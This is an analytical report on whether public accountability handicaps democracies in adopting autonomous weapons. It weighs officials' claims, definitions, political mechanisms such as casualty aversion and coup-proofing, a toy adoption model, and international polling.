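# Does public accountability handicap democracies in adopting autonomous weapons?

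## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have relied on narrow versions for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles. Better AI is now extending this ability to aircraft, boats and swarms of small drones, and the largest military powers are competing over it.

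Many officials, investors and scholars hold that democracies adopt autonomous systems later or less than authoritarian rivals do, and will suffer for it in war. They attribute the difference to public accountability, meaning the duty of leaders to answer to people who can remove, block, sue or expose them. The argument has no settled name, so this report calls it "the handicap claim". It bears on defence budgets, on how much oversight legislatures demand, and on restraint agreements, the treaties or political commitments by which states would limit the development, fielding or use of these weapons.

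### Who makes the claim

Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, gave an early version of the claim on 14 December 2015 at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), he offered the hypothesis that authoritarian regimes, which see people as the weak link, "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". His evidence was that Soviet planners had wanted their network of sensors and long-range missiles to be fully automated. A few months later, the Daily Herald reported, Work added a second motive, that autonomous weapons keep the power to act among a handful of leaders. He did not think the United States would lose this contest, and expected people who had grown up in a democracy to get more out of the same technology. He was also trying to persuade Congress to sustain a programme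 of wargames, experiments and demonstrations that he put at $12 billion to $15 billion.

In August 2016 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, warned that others would let machines decide to fire: "They are not going to be as constrained as we are." He meant that concern for civilians constrains the US and slows its decisions. Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016) reports his description of an Israeli experiment in which a tank sensed incoming fire, swung its gun towards the source and then waited for a person to shoot. Kendall said automating that last step would take "nothing". Army leaders at the same event politely disagreed with him, and a Pentagon spokesman then said he had not proposed changing policy.

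More recent versions emphasize central command. In the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025), a transcript of a panel on AI and China, the Pentagon's research chief Emil Michael worried that when Chinese leaders make something a national priority "they can dictate top down". Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, told *The Axios Show* in March 2026 that authoritarian regimes have "certain structural advantages" and that China was pushing AI into its military and police much faster than the United States. The Daily Caller News Foundation (2026) reported the interview and noted that Anduril had won a $20 billion Pentagon contract two days earlier. A month later, the software company Palantir published a manifesto warning that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about AI weapons. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini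 manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*, interprets that line as aimed at employees who resist military work. More than half of Palantir's revenue comes from government sales, according to Fortune (2026).

Nearly everyone in this list buys or sells what they say the country needs more of. That is a reason to check their claims, but not to reject them. The bigger difficulty is that the claims differ. Work's is about why autocrats might want autonomy more, which could be true even if democracies had no handicap. Kendall's is about how weapons are used, since two armies could own the same weapon and one could insist on pausing for a human decision. Michael and Luckey's is about the power to give orders. Only Palantir blames public argument. Someone could accept the first three claims and still reject the claim that public accountability handicaps democracies.

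*The 30-Day problem* (Enow, 2026), a student essay, gives the fullest statement of the mechanism. It describes a "democracy speed gap" in which privacy law, legislative oversight, procurement rules and public accountability can take months or years, whereas Beijing could choose an AI model for its surveillance apparatus on Monday and run it nationwide by Friday. That timetable is hypothetical. Enow doubts that the speed is worth having, and she starts from a January 2026 Pentagon directive that fits the claim poorly, because it requires the latest AI models to be deployed within 30 days of their public release.

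### What counts as an autonomous weapon

People on both sides of this argument slide between three kinds of technology.

The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a shipborne defence from the 1980s, is an autonomous weapon system. It can detect an incoming threat and fire at it faster than any sailor could. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person who decides. The Maven Smart System, which US Central Command has used in its 2026 campaign against Iran, is a decision-support system, not a weapon. A remotely piloted drone, such as the Gray Eagle that the US Army flies alongside its Apache helicopters, is controlled by a person elsewhere who decides when to shoot. An "uncrewed system" is any vehicle with no one aboard, whether remotely piloted or autonomous, and a "drone" is an uncrewed system that flies.

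The distinction between remotely piloted and autonomous weapons matters militarily because an enemy can jam the data link that a remotely piloted drone needs. The president of Shield AI, a company that builds self-flying software, told The Cipher Brief that Russian, Chinese and Iranian jamming is the reason drones need to fly without satellite navigation, communications or remote pilots. The distinction also means that a country's long experience with piloted drones is weak evidence of how its public would react to a weapon that picks its own targets.

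A second set of terms describes the human's role. CNAS (2015), published by the think tank that hosted Work's speech, distinguishes three roles. A human "in the loop" must approve an action before the machine takes it, a human "on the loop" can intervene but the machine does not wait for approval, and a human "out of the loop" cannot intervene.

None of these terms is generally accepted. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, argue in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026) that people use "autonomous weapon" for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a machine that decides on its own whom to kill. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree. After a decade of talks, negotiators in Geneva have only recently agreed on how to characterise such weapons, which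 falls short of a definition. The dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic was partly about the difference between the company's phrase "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon systems".

It is hard to measure which country is ahead because the answer can depend on how "autonomous weapon" is defined. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) lists air defences, active protection systems (which shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle) and robotic sentry guns as able to engage targets autonomously. By that standard, the United States has had autonomous weapons since the 1980s. A definition limited to machines that search for people to attack would exclude those decades of experience.

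A worse problem is that if only a software setting separates a supervised weapon from an autonomous one, as with Kendall's tank, outsiders cannot tell them apart by looking. The Center for Public Integrity made the same point about American designs, which kept a human approval step that "only minor modifications" would remove. Pentagon rules require senior officials to review such a change but do not forbid it. Any count of autonomous weapons therefore depends partly on what governments choose to disclose, and governments that answer to a legislature and a press probably disclose more.

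### Inventing a weapon, fielding it and using it well

Claims about the race also mix up stages. Invention and prototypes come first, then fielding, which means delivering a working system to the units that will use it. Adoption covers everything from first purchase to routine use by ordinary units. Even routine use does not guarantee effective use, which depends on training, tactics and whether soldiers trust the machine.

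A country can do well at one stage of adopting a weapon and badly at the next. Luckey told the Hoover Institution (2026) that Anduril's autonomous fighter, the Fury, went from contract to first flight in 556 days, which he called close to a record. But a first flight is a milestone for a prototype. Work described the general pattern to CNAS (2020), saying that the Pentagon had many experiments and prototypes under way and that it was fair to ask why it was not being more aggressive.

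Some judgments about whether China or the United States leads in AI seem contradictory because they concern different stages, such as invention and adoption. In Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021), Work put China ahead in several areas of AI, including access to data. At the Reagan forum in 2025, Michael put the United States ahead, citing its companies and chips. In March 2026, Luckey called the American lead "extremely small", referring largely to how fast China puts AI to use, but in May he said the Chinese were not even close in inventing new things. The handicap claim is about adoption, so neither American leadership in invention nor a Chinese prototype at a parade shows whether it is true.

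### How the public can hold leaders to account

Elections let voters remove a government but give them little control over which weapons it gives up. Legislatures have more precise control because they write the budget and the annual defence bill. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that in July 2026 members of Congress from both parties proposed safeguards on AI weapons, most likely to be passed through that bill. By October the Senate's draft contained dozens of pages of rules on the Pentagon's use of AI and autonomous weapons. But legislators do not only push for delay. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst accepted that money for autonomous weapons was about to rise steeply and complained that the department's policy "has to scale with it", according to the Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons,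 senators argue*.

Courts can order officials to act or stop, and the press can expose what officials would rather hide. In March 2026, a federal judge ruled against parts of the Pentagon's press policy. The department responded by closing the reporters' workspaces inside the building and moving them to an annex, according to Axios' *Future of Defense* (2026). The case concerned journalists' access, not weapons, but it shows that an official can lose in court and still make scrutiny harder. Campaign groups work mostly through channels other than the courts and the press. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), for example, asked the two armed services committees to require by law that humans make the decision to kill, and to make sure they do more than rubber-stamp a machine's recommendation.

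It is debatable whether resistance from companies and their staff counts as public accountability. Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over the work. In 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its limits on using its AI in fully autonomous weapons. Michael came to see those limits as an irrational obstacle to competing with China, SecurityWeek reported, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* explains that this label restricts military contractors from doing business with the company. Luckey thinks a company's refusal is closer to the opposite of public accountability. In *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026), he wants such choices left "in the hands of the people"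 and not with firms. He has a point, since nobody elected Anthropic. But a state that must answer to courts and the press finds it harder to force an unwilling supplier to cooperate, so this channel belongs on the list, though evidence about firms should not be treated as evidence about voters.

### Slowness that has nothing to do with the public

Much of what people call democratic slowness is ordinary bureaucracy. Luckey himself most often blames the cost-plus contract, which pays a firm its costs plus a percentage, so a supplier who works faster and cheaper earns less. Christian Brose of Anduril, testifying to the House Select Committee on the CCP, blamed decades of buying small numbers of expensive weapons that are slow to build. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed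 decision-makers at AI firms and found that they regard the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, which he ranks among the biggest obstacles. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, traces eight bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as a case study.

Autocracies also have procurement offices, rival armed services and favoured suppliers. To judge whether accountability causes a delay, it helps to ask if the delay would remain were nobody outside the government able to remove, block, sue or expose the people in charge. Delays caused by cost-plus incentives would remain, but a pause that a defence minister orders for fear of a parliamentary inquiry would not. Some delays are harder to classify, such as those caused by competition and audit rules that a legislature imposed to stop waste. Regime type, a country's place on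 a scale from autocracy to democracy in datasets such as Polity or V-Dem, is only a rough stand-in for accountability, because two countries with the same score can have very different ministries.

### The five premises

The handicap claim holds only if five things are all true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the claim would have about a 33% chance. They are not really independent, so the figure only illustrates how a claim with many conditions can be much less likely than any one of them.

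1. Publics object to autonomy more than leaders do. Surveys would refute this if ordinary people turned out to be as willing as officials and officers to use autonomous weapons, or if their objections faded once they heard that the weapon worked better or that a rival had it. The comparison with leaders is essential. Work said in 2015 that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, and the Army's leaders told Kendall much the same. If restraint comes from the professionals' own convictions, voters are not causing it.

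2. The objection reaches decisions. A record of programmes going ahead unchanged in the face of majority opposition would count against this, as would cancellations that trace back to cost or technical failure. So would cases like Maven in 2018, if it turned out that the change of contractor cost the Pentagon little time.

3. The objection delays systems without improving them. The evidence to look for is whether weapons that went through outside scrutiny fail less often, hit fewer of the wrong people and win more trust from the troops who use them. Work told Breaking Defense (2017) that part of the answer to unpredictable AI lay in the Pentagon's cautious testing, the very process that reformers like to mock. If he was right, some of the delay buys reliability and should not count as a loss.

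4. Authoritarian rivals lack equally strong brakes. Delays of similar length in Russia or China, from other causes, would refute this. One candidate is coup-proofing, the measures by which a ruler weakens the armed forces' ability to overthrow the regime, often at the cost of fighting power. The investor Joe Lonsdale suggested another at the Reagan forum: Chinese local officials own many of the businesses that AI would displace, and they will not let that happen. The comparison has to be between each side's total delay, because a democracy with one extra brake may still be the faster of the two.

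5. The delay costs military advantage. Wars in which the later adopter fought just as well, or caught up within months by copying, would refute this. The answer may differ by type of weapon. Software spreads quickly, and Work expected "a lot of fast followers". Ships do not: Luckey reckons that rebuilding the US Navy around autonomy would take about five years to yield anything useful and ten to yield anything really interesting, so a year lost there would be harder to win back.

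## How could answering to voters slow or speed adoption?

Public accountability gives leaders reasons to adopt autonomous weapons quickly as well as reasons to wait, but people who claim it handicaps democracies tend to mention only the reasons to wait. The suspicion that democracy is a military handicap is much older than AI. John F. Kennedy thought a democracy was at a disadvantage when competing with a system of government "built primarily for war". *Democracy and Victory* (Desch 2002) quotes him but argues that regime type hardly matters in war.

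### Reasons to wait

*Killer drones* (Sauer and Schörnig, 2012), drawing on the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, describes the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. If neither the designer nor the commander could foresee the machine's choice, prosecuting either of them seems unjust, and punishing the machine is meaningless. Sparrow's concern is ethical, but politicians also have a practical reason to worry. Voters can easily blame the minister who approved the weapon, whereas a ruler who controls the press can hope that nobody hears of the accident.

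Accountability for accidents slows a democracy only if its voters care about the victims, and they may not care much about foreign ones. *Restraint or Propellant*, an analysis of interstate wars between 1900 and 2003, found democracies significantly more likely than other states to kill more than fifty thousand noncombatants. That period includes both world wars, so the result may be a poor guide to how a public would react to one filmed mistake today. But it is consistent with research reviewed by Sauer and Schörnig, in which democracies put their own soldiers' lives above those of enemy civilians and show restraint only while they are confident of winning. Sauer and Schörnig also mention that General Stanley McChrystal cut back strikes by piloted drones in Afghanistan to spare civilians and that his successor largely reversed the order, though commanders rather than voters made both decisions.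 An accident would probably do a government much more political damage if the machine killed the country's own troops or citizens than if it killed foreigners.

Legal review may also slow adoption. Democracies write the law of war into their military manuals more readily than other states, and comply with it better once they have ratified a treaty, according to studies that Sauer and Schörnig cite. Lawyers who take that law seriously have to ask whether an autonomous weapon can tell soldiers from civilians and keep the harm in proportion to the military aim, and who is responsible for what it does. These hard questions take time to answer. But the review need not end in a refusal, since international law does not prohibit uncrewed weapons as such. Some of the delay would probably remain even without pressure from voters, because the legal profession expects government lawyers to do this work.

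Elected leaders also face pressure to limit military spending, because parliaments, auditors and the press look for waste and voters prefer other spending to weapons. Sauer and Schörnig cite Benjamin Fordham and Thomas Walker's finding that more democratic states spend less on their armed forces in peacetime. *The political cost of war mobilization in democracies and dictatorships* reports that between 1950 and 2001, democratic leaders were more likely than dictators to lose office because of wartime spending.

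Pressure to save money, however, can also favor drones, because the crewed alternative is often expensive. In 2004 the US Army cancelled the Comanche, a fast and stealthy helicopter, and turned to drones that were slow and easy to see on radar. But it isn't clear that drones are cheaper. Sauer and Schörnig quote an estimate that a single Predator or Reaper, both remotely piloted, needed as many as 170 people to launch, fly and repair it and to handle its images. A budget committee trying to save money could reasonably choose either drones or crewed aircraft.

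The most general argument that democracies move slowly is about veto points, where someone can block a decision. In the standard version, by the political scientist George Tsebelis, the more actors who must agree to a change, the harder it is to move away from the status quo. Germany offers a mild example, though it involves armed drones rather than autonomous weapons. Opposition parties in the Bundestag kept asking why the government wanted armed drones, and ministers had to give reasons. In January 2013, they told one party that the drones would protect ground troops and keep enemy forces under constant threat (SWP 2013).

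The veto points that can block a new weapons programme can also protect an existing one once it has money, factories and supporters in the legislature. Northrop Grumman used lobbyists and political connections to keep one version of its Global Hawk surveillance drone in production, despite operating flaws and suggestions from within the Air Force to drop it. The economist Christopher Coyne describes this case in Lake, Coyne and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12* (2016), a set of reviews of a book on why democracies fight. Because veto points make programmes hard both to start and to cancel, which effect matters more for autonomous weapons depends on how many programmes are already under way.

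### Reasons to hurry

Answering to voters could speed adoption because voters punish leaders when soldiers die, so leaders look for ways to fight with fewer people at risk. Erik Gartzke argued in 2001 that if elected leaders do fear casualties, they should spend money on equipment in place of troops before any war begins.

Sauer and Schörnig apply this reasoning to uncrewed systems. They describe a "casualty trap", in which a government breaks off an operation to avoid further deaths before it has achieved anything. Uncrewed systems could help governments avoid this trap because they put no crew at risk. They also seem cheaper than crewed aircraft, and they can fly low and wait for a clear shot without endangering a pilot, which seems to satisfy the laws of war. Democratic leaders therefore see them as a "silver bullet". As a first check, Sauer and Schörnig counted 34 countries that owned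 medium or heavy drones and found that 24 were democracies, though wealth may explain some of this, since rich countries can buy more of everything.

In *Democratic Militarism*, Jonathan Caverley argues that voters judge military force by how much of the burden falls on them. A few very rich people pull up the average income, so the voter in the middle of the income scale earns less than average and pays less than an equal share of taxes. If the army also relies on machines and volunteers, that voter is unlikely to be drafted or bereaved. Because the burden falls largely on other people, the voter asks for more military force than the country as a whole should want. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else bears the losses. Greater inequality makes the problem worse.

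Some of the polling Caverley collects fits his theory well. When a 1967 Harris poll asked Americans what troubled them most about the Vietnam War, casualties or killing came up in 31% of answers and rising cost in only 7%. In 2011, after a decade of war in Iraq and Afghanistan, half of Americans said the wars had made very little difference to their lives. *The Political Economy of Democratic Militarism*, a related paper, reports support for his theory in opinion data from several democracies. The use of the Javelin, an anti-tank missile so expensive that British soldiers call firing one "throwing a Porsche", also fits. *Democratic Militarism* mentions that troops fired more than 2,000 of them in Afghanistan and Iraq, where there were hardly any tanks.

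David Lake, who introduces the roundtable on Caverley's book, admires it but doubts the theory it rests on. Caverley borrows a model of taxes and voting that does badly when economists test it on other kinds of public spending, and Lake sees no reason why it should do better on defence. Another reviewer, Elizabeth Saunders, adds that the typical voter pays little attention to foreign policy. Yet Lake also suspects that autocracies have the opposite bias. Where the rich rule and the poor do the fighting, the rulers lose little by using soldiers and will prefer to use a lot of them. If Lake is right, democracies could still turn to machines sooner than autocracies, even if Caverley's explanation is wrong.

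A government that fears casualties can also hire private military companies, rely on local allies, bomb from a great height or stay out of the war instead of turning to machines. France dealt with the problem in Algeria in the 1950s by spending more money. Between 1955 and 1957 the number of its troops there rose two and a half times, while the cost of the war rose nearly eightfold. Professionals did most of the hard fighting, many middle-class families got exemptions from service, and Algerian recruits filled 90% of the units that held the countryside. Caverley rightly treats this as a democracy shifting the burden of war, but France replaced its conscripts with other men rather than machines.

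A bigger problem is that the theory explains why democracies like drones much better than it explains why they would like machines that choose their own targets. A remotely piloted drone already keeps its pilot out of danger. Taking that pilot out of the decision saves no more lives on one's own side, except where jamming would otherwise force the army to send people, or where the operators have to sit close to the front. *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, an essay on how AI could change war, doesn't separate uncrewed weapons from autonomous ones when it describes the prospect of "wars without body bags" for rich populations that dislike conflict. Sauer and Schörnig do argue for the further step. They say that "autonomy begets autonomy", because as each side's weapons speed up, any pause for a human decision becomes a disadvantage. This is plausible, but the pressure comes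 from the enemy and would push an autocracy just as hard.

Replacing soldiers with machines may also weaken the accountability that made the machines attractive. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that it did not need Congress to authorise its air campaign in Libya, partly because there were no American ground troops who could be killed. Rudolf, in *Killing by Drones*, thinks the availability of remotely piloted drones lowered the threshold for American strikes, and doubts that Washington would have sent teams to Yemen to arrest or kill the same people. A legislature that objects mainly to its own soldiers' deaths has less reason to oppose a war in which none of them die. Democracies that adopt these weapons eagerly also may not gain by them. In the data Caverley uses, democracies have won 62% of their large interstate wars, against 40% for other states, but they have been no more likely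 than others to win against insurgents abroad, where armies need people on the ground who understand the place.

### What an autocrat wants from machines

Soldiers sometimes desert, mutiny or refuse to fire on a crowd, and such a refusal can quickly bring down a regime. Autonomous weapons do none of these things, which gives autocrats a motive to adopt them that elected leaders mostly lack. Robert Work made a similar point when he said authoritarian regimes see people as the weak link. In *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), Michael Horowitz warned that a debate centred on wealthy democracies might overlook what was happening elsewhere.

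Remotely piloted drones give some support to the idea. *Drone Proliferation in the Twenty-first Century*, a handbook chapter, describes them as a new tool for autocrats to secure their regimes. In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann expected states to keep using them against domestic opponents. But a remote pilot can still refuse orders, and only autonomy removes the pilot. This motive, unlike the wish to avoid casualties, therefore applies more strongly to autonomous weapons than to piloted drones.

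*Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) takes the argument furthest. It argues that rulers extended the vote partly because they needed mass armies and had to offer something in return. If AI automates the military, rulers will need fewer willing citizens, coups may become less likely, and autocracy will be easier to maintain. AI could also favour whoever is most willing to deploy it carelessly. This is a forecast about much more capable AI, and it rests on a review of theories about how democracy arose, several of which historians and political scientists dispute.

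It is unclear whether automation protects a ruler from a coup, because somebody has to write the software, update it and hold the codes. A general who wants to seize the capital today must persuade other officers and their troops. An official who controlled an automated garrison might have to persuade very few people, and the weapons would work as well for plotters as for the ruler. An autocrat who sees this will want to give autonomous weapons to a trusted guard, for use against crowds, and may delay giving them to the regular army. Arming the guard would count as adoption, but it would pose little threat to a foreign democracy.

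### Why autocrats may use them badly

Rulers who fear a coup often weaken their own armies deliberately, even with a dangerous enemy at the border. Caitlin Talmadge's article *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2016) explains that the skills that win battles are also useful for overthrowing a government, and that a coup can remove a ruler overnight, whereas a distant war usually leaves time to adapt. In her earlier book, *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Talmadge looks to differences in promotion, training, command and the handling of information to explain why some authoritarian militaries fight well and others terribly.

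Such a ruler promotes loyal officers and may get rid of talented ones, because commanders who win battles gain followers. He restricts exercises, especially those with live ammunition or near the capital. He keeps decisions at the top and rotates commanders before they can form bonds with their troops. He discourages officers from talking to one another, and they learn not to report bad news to their superiors. Talmadge gives Saddam Hussein's Iraq, Argentina under its junta and the Soviet Union from 1937 to 1941 as examples.

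Talmadge was writing about human armies, so applying the argument to autonomous weapons takes some inference. The information problem looks the most damaging. Software that misidentifies targets improves only if somebody reports the mistakes, and officers who fear for their careers will report that it works. Restricted training would also hurt, since crews learn from realistic exercises when to trust a machine and when to switch it off. The effect on command could be good or bad. A ruler who insists on approving every strike loses the speed that autonomy offers. But letting software act on its own is less frightening than letting a colonel do so, because a colonel may have ambitions. A suspicious ruler might therefore get both fast reactions at the front and central control, which human armies find difficult to combine. Autonomy could fix the slowness of centralized command while worsening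 the damage from suppressed bad news.

Talmadge's theory predicts the worst practices in autocracies where one man or a group of officers rules through weak institutions, or where there is a history of coups. Single-party states with strong institutions may be as safe from coups as stable democracies, and as free to build a competent army. She mainly compares North and South Vietnam, whose armies differed greatly although neither state was a democracy. The damage can also be reversed. In *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, Talmadge (2013) finds that Iraq's army fought much better late in its war with Iran, after Saddam changed his mind about which threats were most pressing and adjusted his policies to match. Whether the theory fits Russia and China depends on the specifics of each country, not just on whether it is an autocracy.

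### A worked example

A small model makes it easier to see how these pressures combine. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a leader adopts a system if

w·L + M > h·H

where L is the number of the country's own soldiers' lives that the system saves, M is the military gain, and H is the harm that the leader expects from accidents, all on one rough scale of points. The weight w is the political importance of the country's own deaths, and h is the political price of accidents. Let both weights be 1 in an autocracy and 3 in a democracy.

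System A is an autonomous gun that replaces sentries at an exposed base. It saves many lives but adds little fighting power (L = 4, M = 1, H = 3). System B is a swarm that hunts targets deep in enemy territory, where the army would not have sent people (L = 1, M = 3, H = 3). System C is the same kind of gun as A, but it guards a crowded foreign town, so L = 2, M = 1 and H = 4. The table shows the left side of the inequality minus the right. The last column is for a democracy whose voters care about their own troops but hardly at all about foreign victims.

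| System | Autocracy (w = 1, h = 1) | Democracy (w = 3, h = 3) | Democracy that discounts foreign victims (w = 3, h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sentry gun at a base | +2 | +4 | +10 |
| B: deep-strike swarm | +1 | −3 | +3 |
| C: sentry gun in a foreign town | −1 | −5 | +3 |

In the first two columns, both leaders adopt A, and the democratic leader has more to gain from it. Only the autocrat adopts B. Accountability has changed which systems the democracy adopts, so comparing only sentry guns, or only swarms, would be misleading about who was ahead.

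The condition for adoption favors democracies less than that example suggests. When w and h are equal, it becomes M > w·(H − L). If a system saves more than it harms, any military gain is enough for both leaders. If it harms more than it saves, the democratic leader needs three times as much military gain as the autocrat does. So a democracy with equal weights never adopts a weapon that adds fighting power if the autocracy turns it down. It could adopt one that makes its forces somewhat weaker but saves lives, as the Army may have done when it swapped the Comanche for slower drones. A democracy is the more eager adopter of weapons that add fighting power only if its voters care more about their own dead than about accidents. In the last column, where they do, the democracy adopts all three. The evidence on civilian deaths suggests that real democracies lie between the second column and the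 third.

The model also leaves out time, but it is easy to add. Suppose accidents with the swarm start at an H of 5 and better software lowers H by one point a year. The autocrat adopts just after the first year, once H drops below 4. The democrat with equal weights adopts just after the third, once H drops below 2, a delay of two years. In practice, neither leader knows H. Horowitz (2026) describes "trust gaps" that can open when a technology improves faster than people's confidence in it, and such a gap would lengthen the wait. An army that holds back may also improve more slowly if the software becomes safer through experience in the field.

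Other omissions could raise or lower the swarm's score for the autocrat. *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013) observes that an autocrat who loses a war can lose everything, while citizens mostly face higher taxes, so military gain may count for more with him. Doubling the weight on M raises his score from +1 to +4. Adding a term for control at home would raise it further if the swarm could also watch or threaten his own population. But if a coup-proofed army can extract only a third of the swarm's military value, the original +1 drops to −1, though he might still buy the swarm because nobody dares to tell him about the shortfall.

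The inequality also treats adoption as one leader's yes-or-no choice about one weapon. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a specific weapon, and armies can adopt it for navigation or maintenance long before they let it choose targets. The model also leaves out legislatures, lobbyists and suppliers who might refuse, as Anthropic did in 2026. Horowitz said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that the company was probably right about the limits of language models in such weapons, but that the Pentagon was not using them that way. The weights can change too. Publics tolerate heavy losses when they believe national survival is at stake and far fewer in wars of choice, so w falls in a war of survival, and h probably falls with it. A democracy that rejected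 the swarm in peacetime, with both weights at 3, would accept it once they dropped below 1.5.

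## Do voters oppose autonomous weapons, and do governments yield?

In nearly every country where pollsters have asked, more people oppose autonomous weapons than support them. Much of the opposition fades when people hear that a rival has the weapons, or that they make fewer mistakes than a human pilot. Governments have rarely changed course because of public opposition. Germany held back for years, but on remotely piloted drones rather than autonomous weapons.

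### What people tell pollsters

Campaigners most often quote figures from three online polls by the research company Ipsos. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty banning these weapons, commissioned the second and third. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) gives the wording. Respondents read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that, unlike current drones, could choose and attack targets without human intervention, and then said how they felt about the use of such weapons in war.

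Opposition averaged 56% across 23 countries in January 2017 and 61% across 26 countries in December 2018, according to Human Rights Watch (2019), which coordinated the campaign. The last poll, of 20,505 adults in 28 countries between November 2020 and January 2021, again found 61% opposed, with 21% in favour. The table shows the percentage opposed in five countries. The 2017 figures are calculated from the changes Human Rights Watch published, and the 2020 figures come from its later country breakdown (Human Rights Watch, 2021).

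| Country | January 2017 | December 2018 | Late 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 62 | 74 | 65 |
| Germany | 65 | 72 | 68 |
| Russia | 69 | 59 | 58 |
| United States | 45 | 52 | 55 |
| China | 36 | 60 | 53 |

Opposition to autonomous weapons does not follow regime type. In late 2020, Russians were about as likely to object as Americans. India, a democracy, was the only country surveyed where a majority (56%) supported the weapons.

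These polls are a poor guide to what people would accept in practice because the questions did not specify the enemy, the weapon's purpose or what the army would use instead. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a later study of American attitudes, points out that some respondents may have been objecting to war itself. But when Ipsos asked opponents for their reasons, 66% said that machines should not be allowed to kill, which is an objection specific to autonomy. Opponents also worried that the weapons would be unaccountable (53%) or would malfunction (42%).

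More recent American polling shows the same unease, but also its limits. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 48% opposed the development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons by the United States and 39% supported it. When asked to suppose that other nations had developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Since officials already tell the public that China is building such weapons, the second question may be closer to the choice voters face.

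On 25 February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) found that 79% thought a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of both Democrats and Republicans. Only 21% wanted the country to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% wanted it to research but not deploy them, and 13% opposed even the research. Taken literally, requiring a human decision every time would rule out even the US Navy's automatic ship defences, which few respondents probably had in mind.

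Polls taken after the Pentagon punished Anthropic gave similar results. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, commissioned a Morning Consult poll of 2,200 adults in early March and reported that three-quarters supported limits on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a survey of 1,541 registered voters the same month, found that nearly half sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. ARI has reason to choose questions that favor its position, but its result is close to ITIF's.

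The poll that gave people the most information before asking their views also found strong support for restraint. In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland gave 1,202 adults briefings and the best arguments from each side, which experts on both sides had checked. Afterwards 74% favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, down from 81% in 2024, with almost no gap between the parties. The proposed treaty, described in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, included a UN agency to monitor and enforce the ban. This result is compatible with Gallup's finding, because a treaty that binds every country would remove the rival weapons that make people want their own country to have them.

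### A principle and a weapon

The broadest recent survey suggests that people support human control over life-and-death decisions more firmly in principle than when they judge specific military uses of AI. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries between late January and early March 2026. On a seven-point scale, where 4 is the midpoint, respondents rated how much they agreed that machines should never decide over life and death without human control. They also rated how appropriate it was for the military to use AI in six ways. The table gives average scores for the principle and two of the six uses in five of the countries.

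| Country | Machines should never decide over life and death alone | AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | AI defence system finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 4.67 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.92 | 4.15 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.85 | 4.31 |
| China | 5.49 | 5.41 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.38 | 5.06 |

The autonomous weapon system in the last column was the least popular of the six uses in all nine countries, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain. Americans agreed almost completely that machines should never make such decisions, yet gave a slightly favourable score to a machine that does. The word "defence" and the mention of "enemy units" rather than people probably raised the score. Respondents may also not have noticed the contradiction.

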